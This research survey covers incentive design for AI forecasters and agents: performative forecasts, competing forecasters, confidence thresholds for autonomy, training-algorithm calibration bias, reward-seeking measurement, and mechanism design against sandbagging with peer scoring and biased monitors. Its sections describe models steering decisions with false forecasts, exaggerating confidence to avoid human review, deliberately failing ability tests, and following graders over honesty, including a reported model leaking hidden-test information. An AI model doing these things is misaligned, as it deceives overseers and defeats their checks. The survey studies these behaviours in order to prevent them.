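Training can avoid the problem by treating the outcome as fixed. If the company retrains the model each year to match the previous year's rate of break-ins, forecasts that start at 0 move to 0.2, then 0.28, then 0.31, and approach 1/3. The model does not gain at any step by changing the rate. Reinforcement learning on live forecasts is riskier because it reinforces forecasts that scored well, including those that did so by influencing the event. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that even a model trained only on past events might begin to use its influence once it is deployed and has learned that its forecasts can affect events.

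When a forecast affects the outcome, every possible forecast can be wrong. Suppose an attacker is certain to break in unless the company takes the program offline, and the company does so whenever the forecast probability of a break-in exceeds 1/2. The break-in then happens only if the forecast is 1/2 or lower. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, discuss a similar case, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads to measures that prevent them. They propose asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. In the break-in example, the forecaster could answer that a break-in is certain if the program stays online and impossible if it goes offline, which is correct whatever the company does.

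### Forecasts that guide a choice

Asking for a forecast for each possible response creates a new problem, because the company sees the outcome of only the response it chooses. Suppose it has two possible fixes for a flaw and time to apply one. Fix A works with probability 0.5 and fix B with probability 0.1. The company asks the model how likely each fix is to work, applies the one with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast.

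If the model forecasts honestly, the company applies A and the model's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it instead forecasts 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company applies B and the expected loss is 0.09. The forecast for B is honest, and nobody tests the false one for A. Othman and Sandholm published a similar example in 2010. They also proved, as Hudson recounts, that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the company always takes the action that looks best.

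Chen, Kash and others proposed in 2011 that the decision-maker choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the choice that led to it. The table shows the model's expected loss with and without this correction.

| What the company does | Honest forecasts | Model says 0.05 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies the fix that looks better | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Applies it 90% of the time and the other fix 10% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
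| The same, dividing each loss by the chance of that choice | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Random choice alone is not enough, because the model would get a bad score on A only one time in ten. With the reweighting, the model's expected loss is the sum of its losses on both fixes, whichever looks better, so it can't lower that loss by steering the company's choice.

This requires the company to apply the worse fix a tenth of the time, which lowers its success rate from 50 to 46 per cent. The loss is much greater if one option is disastrous, and a person may be unable to commit to choosing it at random. Choosing bad options less often reduces the harm but makes the scores noisier. If the company picks an option one time in a hundred, it has to multiply the score by 100, so training needs far more data.

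Another repair is to reward the model according to the result. If it gets 1 when the fix works and 0 otherwise, it does best when the company chooses A. This reward alone doesn't make its forecasts honest, because it gets the same reward whether it says 0.5 or 0.9 for A. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a proper score makes the forecast for the chosen fix honest too, as long as the added score is too small to change which fix is best for the model. To set the size of that score, the company needs to know a minimum gap between the values of any two options. It must also measure how much it values each result, which is easy for a fix that either works or doesn't but hard for most important decisions.

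Boeken and colleagues also propose subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty from the Brier loss. If the company applies a fix to n machines and it works on a fraction p̂ of them, the score is

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

which on average equals the squared error of the forecast. An honest forecast of either fix then has an expected loss of 0, so predictable options lose their advantage. The same score makes 1/3 the best forecast in the break-in example, if the company can observe many similar programs under one forecast. But the model is now indifferent between the fixes, and can still talk the company out of A at no cost.

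### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson uses two models and gives each its own score minus the other's, which avoids both random choice and measuring value. If one model steers the company towards a fix that is easy to predict, the other can predict it just as easily, so neither model gains from the steering.

Suppose the company believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each fix. If both models forecast 0.05 for A, the company applies B and both models score 0. But if one of them forecast 0.5 for A instead, the company would apply A and that model would beat the other by 0.20. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes its preferred action and both models forecast that action's outcome honestly. The models have no incentive to misreport the outcomes of the other actions, but they usually have no strict incentive to forecast them accurately either.

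Competition also fixes the problem in the break-in example. If attackers respond to the average of the two forecasts, the only equilibrium is for both models to forecast 1/3. Hudson shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee that the best action is chosen, so a developer is unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

The proofs assume that the models have the same information. Suppose the first model has the correct chances for both fixes, while the second is right about A but mistakenly, though honestly, puts B's chance at 0.45. If the company averages the forecasts, the first model can report 0 for A, which makes B's average slightly higher than A's (0.275 against 0.25). The company then applies B, and the first model beats the second by 0.12. If it had reported A's chance honestly, it would have scored 0.

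Hudson trained models in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, taking into account how each forecast affected the decision-maker's choice. Without competition, the models became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but much worse at predicting outcomes across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When the models competed, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. It still worked when the two forecasters were given slightly different predictions, which is mildly reassuring about cases where forecasters have unequal information.

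### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

Accurate forecasts can mislead if they group outcomes badly. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a user choosing whether to replace an old software system. The user values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0.

| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected value |
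|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| New system | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

The old system is slightly better. But if the forecaster reports only "failure", the figures are 30 per cent for the old system and 25 for the new one. A user who assumes that half of all failures are major would then choose the new system.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single forecaster to supply the simplest grouping of outcomes that leaves out nothing important. It is possible with two forecasters, a proposer who suggests a grouping and a challenger who may split the groups further. The proposer gets a higher score for a simpler grouping, but if a split changes the user's decision, a penalty is subtracted from the proposer's score and added to the challenger's. In equilibrium, the proposer offers the simplest grouping for which no further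 split would change the decision.

They also used the method to have language models pick a small set of unit tests that let a weaker judge tell which of two pieces of code was better. This is close to what the company needs, provided its reviewer can understand a problem once someone points it out.

### When only the best forecaster wins

A company might test several models and deploy only the one with the best score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) explains that when only the best scorer wins, a forecaster can often improve its chance of winning by reporting extreme beliefs.

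If two models both estimate that an event has a 60 per cent chance and both report 0.6, they tie and each wins half the time. If one reports 0.61 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 60 per cent of the time. The other model has the same incentive to report a higher number, and in equilibrium both report 1. Neither gains by lowering its forecast, because a lower forecast would win only if the event failed to happen. Both models would report 0.6 if the company rewarded each according to its own score.

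Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this distortion can persist over a large number of events, contrary to a common assumption. Suppose one model correctly gives each event a 90 per cent chance of going a particular way, while its rivals have no information and forecast 0.5. If the model reports 0.9, it wins as long as fewer than 30 per cent of the events go the other way. If it reports 0.7, it wins as long as fewer than 40 per cent do, because each miss lowers its score less. A clearly better forecaster therefore improves its chance of winning by understating its confidence. The paper also shows that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts.

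When two models compete for a prize on a single event, a lottery can make truthful reporting their best strategy. If a model's chance of winning is one half plus half the amount by which its Brier loss is lower than its rival's, it maximises that chance by reporting its belief. However, the worse forecaster sometimes wins. Witkowski and colleagues designed a truthful selection method for many events, and they prove that its chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Picking the highest score does not guarantee this even when everyone is honest, and in extreme cases a perfect forecaster has no chance of winning.

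Prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes. The organisers eventually had to require participants to publish comments. One of the platform's ten best forecasters admitted commenting less because keeping quiet paid better. Hudson's competing models would have the same reason to withhold evidence from each other.

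Platforms that rank people by their average Brier loss also encourage them to avoid hard questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she knows that probability exactly.

### Rewarding a model for autonomy

Suppose the company now lets the model apply a fix without human review if its stated confidence is at least 0.8, and training rewards the model for finishing tasks this way. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that three aims then conflict: choosing the most useful action, reporting confidence accurately and always acting without approval.

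The conflict follows almost directly from the definitions. If the best fix has a 0.6 chance of working, an honest model reports 0.6 and the company refuses approval. To get approval, the model must exaggerate that chance or switch to a safer but less useful fix. The model can achieve any two of the aims, as long as every task has a safe enough alternative.

Suppose a model believes the probability is 0.6, but approval requires a report of at least 0.8. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 raises the model's expected penalty by (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. If approval is worth 0.05 to the model, it does better to report 0.8. In general, it does better to exaggerate whenever approval is worth more than the squared distance between its belief and the approval threshold.

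A model may not learn this exaggeration in training. If the bar is sharp, a small increase from 0.6 only lowers the reward, so training won't push the model toward 0.8 unless it happens to report 0.8 by chance. If the bar is gradual, each increase in reported confidence slightly improves the chance of approval, so even small exaggerations raise the reward.

### How far the trilemma reaches

The trilemma uses "calibration" in a stricter sense than usual, requiring the model to report its exact belief on every task. Ordinary calibration is compatible with the other two aims. If half of the model's fixes have a 0.95 chance of working and half have a 0.75 chance, it can report 0.85 for all of them. It is then perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense and always gets approval. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that such reports don't help the company decide which fixes to review.

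Exaggerated reports don't necessarily lead to bad decisions either. Lovén and colleagues prove that the company can sometimes offset them exactly by raising its approval threshold. If approval is worth 0.01 to the model and the company wants to approve fixes with at least a 0.8 chance of working, it can set the threshold at 0.9. Models with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 then exaggerate to reach the threshold. Models with lower beliefs would lose more by exaggerating that far than they would gain from approval, so the company approves only the fixes it wanted to, and all of them.

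This works only if the company knows what approval is worth, and that value is the same for every task and not too high. If approval is worth 0.05, even a bar of 1 lets through fixes with a 0.78 chance of working.

The incentive to exaggerate also depends on the model receiving the approval reward whether or not the fix works. A developer who controls the reward can instead give the model w if an approved fix works and subtract 4w if it doesn't, which is the exam-style penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.8. If a fix has a 0.6 chance of working, the company still refuses to approve it, and the model has no reason to exaggerate because it would expect to lose w from approval. Adding the Brier score makes honesty strictly best at every level of confidence.

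Lovén and colleagues consider a different situation, in which the model values approval for its own sake and the developer cannot redesign that value. Even then, the company can offset the value if it is known. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to add a payment that cancels the expert's interest in the decision. If approval is worth 0.05 to the model, the company can add 0.05 to the model's reward whenever the company refuses approval. If the true value is 0.06, the remaining 0.01 gives the model an incentive to exaggerate only when its belief is within 0.1 of the bar. A scoring rule that curves more sharply near the bar would narrow this range further. The company cannot set the added reward without some limit on what the model might value, a problem the next section discusses.

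Lovén and colleagues suggest two other solutions. One is to hand tasks below the bar to a competent person or model, with some means of enforcing honest reports. The other is to take the confidence report from a separate critic that knows what the acting model knows but is rewarded only by the Brier score. Both remove autonomy on the uncertain tasks. The critic is the more useful idea because its reward gives it no reason to exaggerate, but an equally well-informed critic may be hard to find.

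Their experiment tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. For each task, a program picked one of up to 32 answers using a formula that combined the Brier score with a bonus for confidence above the bar. Confidence came from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Without the bonus, selecting among 32 answers halved the Brier loss compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the loss was 41 per cent higher than without it. When the bar was 0.7 and the model's real accuracy on a task was below it, 66 per cent of selected answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 per cent of single answers.

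The pattern held for two other model families, but it follows largely from the selection formula, which favoured answers above the bar by design. Lovén and colleagues did not train a model on this reward, so the experiment does not show whether a model would learn to exaggerate to win approval.

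## Whether trained models follow the incentives

In the theory of scoring rules, a reporter works out the expected score of every possible report and gives the one with the highest. In training, the model instead writes some replies, and an algorithm converts their scores into adjustments to the model that make high-scoring replies more likely. That conversion can undo the property that made the score reward honesty.

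### Dividing scores by their spread

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, has the model write a group of replies to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Replies with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.

The subtraction is harmless, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division can make a strictly proper score produce overconfidence. To see why, suppose 70 per cent of programs of a certain kind have a flaw, and in a group of two replies the model reports 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other.

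| | Flaw exists (70%) | No flaw (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss of reporting 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** |
| Brier loss of reporting 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Training signal for 0.7 after division | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Training signal for 0.9 after division | +1 | −1 | **+0.4** |

The report of 0.9 usually scores slightly better than the alternative but occasionally scores much worse. The division makes all these differences the same size, so training reinforces the overconfident report. A report of 0.99 would then beat 0.9 in the same way. In larger groups, once the model's reports cluster together, the divided scores are almost linear in the report. Absolute error is also linear in the report, and it rewards claims of certainty.

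Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a minimal simulated model that chose among 99 probabilities for questions in 20 categories. Trained using GRPO with a logarithmic score, the model learned to report the highest available probability when the true one was above one half and the lowest when it was below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

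Accuracy was almost identical with and without the division in both experiments, because rounding 0.7 up to 0.99 doesn't change a yes-or-no answer. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss the problem. Two other common algorithms, which do not divide by the spread, also produced well-calibrated models. Bereket and Leskovec did not train a model on the Brier score, but they calculated its training signal and found a similar bias. RLCR avoids the problem because its developers left out the division.

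Even an undistorted score can leave a model's reports biased if training stops before they reach the optimum. Tan and colleagues got low accuracy on easy DeepMath problems with a cautious scheme. Under that scheme, a model that gives its answer a 0.7 probability of being correct loses 0.13 in expected reward if it overstates its confidence by 0.2, but only 0.05 if it understates it by 0.2. Under RLCR, it loses 0.04 in either case.

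### Keeping only the ranking

Some training methods discard the sizes of the scores. Qiu and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one. But the guarantees of peer prediction apply to average scores, and an answer can have a higher average score than another without scoring higher in most comparisons.

Suppose two models each report a flaw in 10 per cent of programs. When one finds a flaw, the other finds it 40 per cent of the time. Under the original logarithmic peer score, a model that has found a flaw faces these scores:

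| Report | Other model says "flaw" (40%) | Other model says "no flaw" (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flaw" (honest) | 1.39 | −0.41 | **0.31** |
| "No flaw" | −0.41 | 0.04 | −0.14 |

The honest answer has a much higher average score, but "no flaw" scores higher 60 per cent of the time, so training on which answer scored higher would favour the false one. Averaging over several peers helps. If three peers each independently find the flaw 40 per cent of the time, the honest answer wins about 78 per cent of comparisons. Qiu and colleagues added up scores over several participants, and their training restored accuracy. The guarantee therefore does not fully cover training on rankings, but the ranking caused no visible failure in their work.

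Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, study the same problem in people. A worker who receives a bonus for passing a threshold, or a student who cares only about a letter grade, does not value every point equally. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for schemes in which, for every possible score, honesty is at least as likely as any other strategy to reach it. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers more points to fewer, however unevenly they value them.

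They know of no peer prediction scheme that achieves this without strong assumptions. Peer Truth Serum, for example, rewards agreement in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In the example above, agreeing on "flaw" earns 10 points and agreeing on "no flaw" earns 1.11. Honest models average 1.33 points per program, while a model that always says "flaw" averages 1. But the model that always says "flaw" earns the top score on 10 per cent of programs, while an honest model earns it on 4 per cent. A developer who trained only on top-scoring answers would therefore select for calling every program flawed.

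A lottery repairs any honest scheme whose scores have a fixed minimum and maximum. The company rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the model's chance of winning a single prize. Because the model either wins the prize or does not, the strategy with the highest average score also gives it the best chance of winning. The model that has found a flaw wins 40 per cent of the time if it answers honestly and about 15 per cent of the time if it answers "no flaw".

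The lottery adds a lot of noise, so the reward reflects the quality of the answers less accurately. Zhang and colleagues partly offset this by dividing the questions into groups, running a lottery for each group and averaging the results. For two-answer questions, they also propose fixing in advance how many answers of each kind count and flipping any surplus at random, so that a respondent gains nothing by overusing the more common answer.

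### Does the model pursue the score?

A model that gives honest answers under a sound training signal may have learned to report what it believes, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. (A grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor.)

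Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

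The grader's preferences must conflict with users' because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified each model's target.

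They then examined several stages of a training run for OpenAI's 2025 model o3. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages. Its preferences among the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

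| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reading the documents did not make the late model more dishonest, since it had broken the promise about as often beforehand. It became honest when it learned from documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described the leadership as preferring task completion. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

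These were unreleased versions of an old model, but Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour in newer ones. During testing, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from those that are hard to exploit. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

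The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one model, so it casts more doubt on how far the o3 result generalizes than on the result itself.

One possible explanation for the difference is how varied the training was. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while finding out what the grader rewards is a strategy that works almost everywhere. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This should help researchers test such explanations.

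### Why score-seeking cuts both ways

Scoring theory describes agents that seek a high score. If a model is such an agent, and knows that the company uses the Brier rule and will learn the truth, it does best by reporting what it believes, even on a kind of question that never came up in training. A model that has only picked up habits may not do so on unfamiliar questions, as the RLCR model's poor calibration on some of them showed.

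But the theory's unwelcome results also apply to a model that seeks a high score. If it expects the company's reviewer to judge its answer, it will predict the reviewer's judgement. Højmark and colleagues also point out that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model which behaviour scores badly in that setting, without changing its aim.

The incentive to report honestly also weakens when the model expects to be scored less often, and it disappears when the model expects no scoring. Reporting 0.5 instead of a belief of 0.9 raises the expected Brier loss by 0.16. If the model thinks the company scores only one answer in a hundred, the expected increase is 0.0016, and any stake in the company's decision worth more than that outweighs it. A model that had learned honesty as a habit might stay honest even without scoring, which makes it safer in use than a model that follows the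 incentive, even though the theory covers its behavior less fully.

Since ordinary training rewards cannot reveal which kind of model a developer has, it is worth asking what the developer can achieve without knowing.

### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

Economists have long studied how to deal with agents whose aims and abilities are private. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) adapts that theory to AI. The agent's *type* consists of its preferences, available actions and information. The designer knows only how likely each type is. The agent first makes a report, which can be anything the designer responds to, such as a test result or a proposed action. It then acts, and its reward can depend on both the report and the action.

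In the theory, a model's "preferences" can simply summarise its consistent choices, so the model need not want anything in a human sense. It also need not plan its deceptions, because developers who retrain models when they detect misconduct leave in place the misconduct that appears only when nobody is checking.

A model can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its ability, and Bergemann and colleagues build this asymmetry into the theory. They prove that any outcome a designer can achieve is also achievable by a scheme in which each type of model reports its type honestly and then follows the designer's instructions. The scheme must also deter a model from pretending to be weak and then doing something a weak model could not.

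### When testing a model helps

Suppose the model sets how strictly a program restricts access. The right strictness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The model has access to the right value, but the company does not and cannot check it afterwards. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen strictness and the right one. The model is biased toward rules that are stricter than the right value by an amount b. A model of ability c can enforce rules only up to strictness c. The company tests the model's ability and then caps how strict its rules may be.

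If the company knew both numbers, the best cap would be the lower of 1 − b and c. The table gives this ideal cap for two pairs of models.

| How bias varies with ability | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| More able, less biased | Ability 0.6, bias 0.3: cap 0.6 | Ability 1, bias 0.1: cap 0.9 |
| More able, more biased | Ability 0.8, bias 0.1: cap 0.8 | Ability 1, bias 0.4: cap 0.6 |

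In the first pair, the stronger model gets the looser cap and gains nothing by hiding its ability. The weaker model would benefit from that cap but cannot pass the test for it. The company does as well as it would with full information.

In the second pair, the stronger model would get a tighter cap, so it does better to fail the test and get 0.8. This is *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. To prevent it, the company must never lower the cap as the test score rises, and its best option is then to give both models the same cap, which makes the test useless. If the two models are equally likely, that cap is about 0.71.

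If bias rises with ability and then falls, the company should give a range of middling models the same cap and loosen it for those that demonstrate high ability. Tests that a model can fail on purpose are therefore least useful to a company that believes more capable models are more dangerous. This result applies to tests that decide how much freedom a model gets, but not to tests that a model cannot recognise or has no reason to fail.

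### Scoring models on what they imply about each other

With several models, the company can use peer prediction to control actions as well as elicit reports. Suppose half of all programs have a flaw. Two models check each program. If it has a flaw, exactly one of them finds it, and neither raises false alarms. Each model gains 1 from approving a program, whether or not it is clean. The company wants only clean programs approved, meaning those in which neither model finds a flaw.

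A model that has found a flaw assigns probability 1 to the other model having found none. A model that has found no flaw assigns this a probability of 2/3. The company treats each report as the corresponding forecast and scores it with a version of the Brier rule in which higher scores are better.

| What the model found | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for lying |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 1.00 | 0.78 |
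| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The company then tells both models whether to approve the program, subtracts from each model's reward whatever it gains by following that instruction, and sets an unlimited penalty for disobeying. A model that hides a flaw still gets to approve the program, but the subtraction cancels what it gains from approval, leaving it with only the lower score.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can make any feasible behaviour an equilibrium, provided the rewards are large enough and different types hold different beliefs about the other models. The scheme works for hidden preferences and abilities as well as for findings about code. The closer the types' beliefs are, the larger the rewards must be. If two types' estimates of the probability that the other model found a flaw differ by only one percentage point, the score may need a weight 5,000 times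 the largest difference in how much they value an action.

The company must also know in advance which types are possible and what each believes about the others, whereas Qiu and colleagues got such probabilities from an expert model. Honesty is again only one equilibrium, and Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to later work. They treat the result as a benchmark for what peer scoring could do in ideal conditions.

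### A biased monitor that still gets the right action

The company might instead have a weaker model monitor the stronger one. The monitor cannot determine how strict the access rules should be, but it can detect the strong model's bias, perhaps by reading that model's reasoning. The monitor is also biased, toward rules that are too strict by 0.1. The table gives the company's expected loss for three kinds of authority it could grant.

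| What the monitor controls | Strong model unbiased | Strong model's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the strong model or imposing a fixed setting | **0** | 0.090 |
| Which settings the strong model may choose | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The strong model's reward | 0.010 | **0.010** |

A monitor that controls the reward can steer the strong model exactly, but towards the monitor's own preference, so the rules are always 0.1 too strict. Giving the monitor more power helps if the strong model is probably biased, but otherwise makes the result worse. With these numbers, letting the monitor control the permitted settings is best when the chance of a bias of 0.3 is between about 9 and 12 per cent.

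The company can do better by limiting which rewards the monitor may choose. Each allowed reward cancels a particular bias, so by choosing one, the monitor in effect reports how biased the strong model is. If the report is correct, the strong model chooses the right strictness. Left to itself, a monitor that prefers strict rules would understate the bias, leaving some of it in place.

To prevent this, each reward also allows two absurd settings, one far too strict and one far too loose. The company sets their value so that the strong model chooses one only when the monitor has misreported. Suppose the strong model's bias is 0.3, the monitor reports 0.2 and the absurdly strict setting is 1.6. The strong model then makes the rules 0.1 too strict, as the monitor wants, when the right value is below 0.9, but chooses 1.6 when it is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss is 0.03, compared with 0.01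 for an honest report.

Honesty is the monitor's single best choice, and the company needs to know only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias. But the scheme is sensitive to honest mistakes. If the monitor mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.25, the strong model chooses the absurd setting in about 5 per cent of cases. The scheme therefore suits a monitor that is biased but perceptive, and the weak evaluators discussed earlier are often not perceptive enough.

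### What each result assumes

All three results assume that each agent chooses whatever is best for it, counting both its reward and its own preferences. They also rely on the following conditions.

| Result | What the company knows or controls | What must be true of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests succeed or fail depending on how bias varies with ability | How bias varies with ability; a cap it can enforce | The model knows the right action, can hide ability but cannot fake it, and has a bias in a known direction |
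| Scoring models on each other can support any feasible behaviour | Every possible type and its beliefs; unlimited rewards and penalties; the actions taken | Different types hold different beliefs about the others, and the other models are honest |
| A biased monitor can induce the ideal action | A limit on the monitor's bias; the list of rewards | The monitor sees the strong model's bias exactly and dislikes absurd actions; the strong model knows the right action |

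The requirement that a model choose the best action is hard to meet. The peer scheme depends on the sizes of its scores, so a training algorithm that divides them by their spread or keeps only their ranking could break it. The monitor's scheme works only if the strong model responds precisely to small differences in reward near the point where an absurd setting becomes attractive.

The framework also covers only a single round of reporting and acting, although it can treat a long series of actions as one choice. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to a continuing relationship in which a model's aims and abilities can change and its behaviour today affects its permissions tomorrow. The company can then use future freedom as a reward for honesty now. Better monitoring gives the company more options, but telling the model everything the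 monitoring finds is not always best, because this information changes the model's incentives to behave well where nobody can see.
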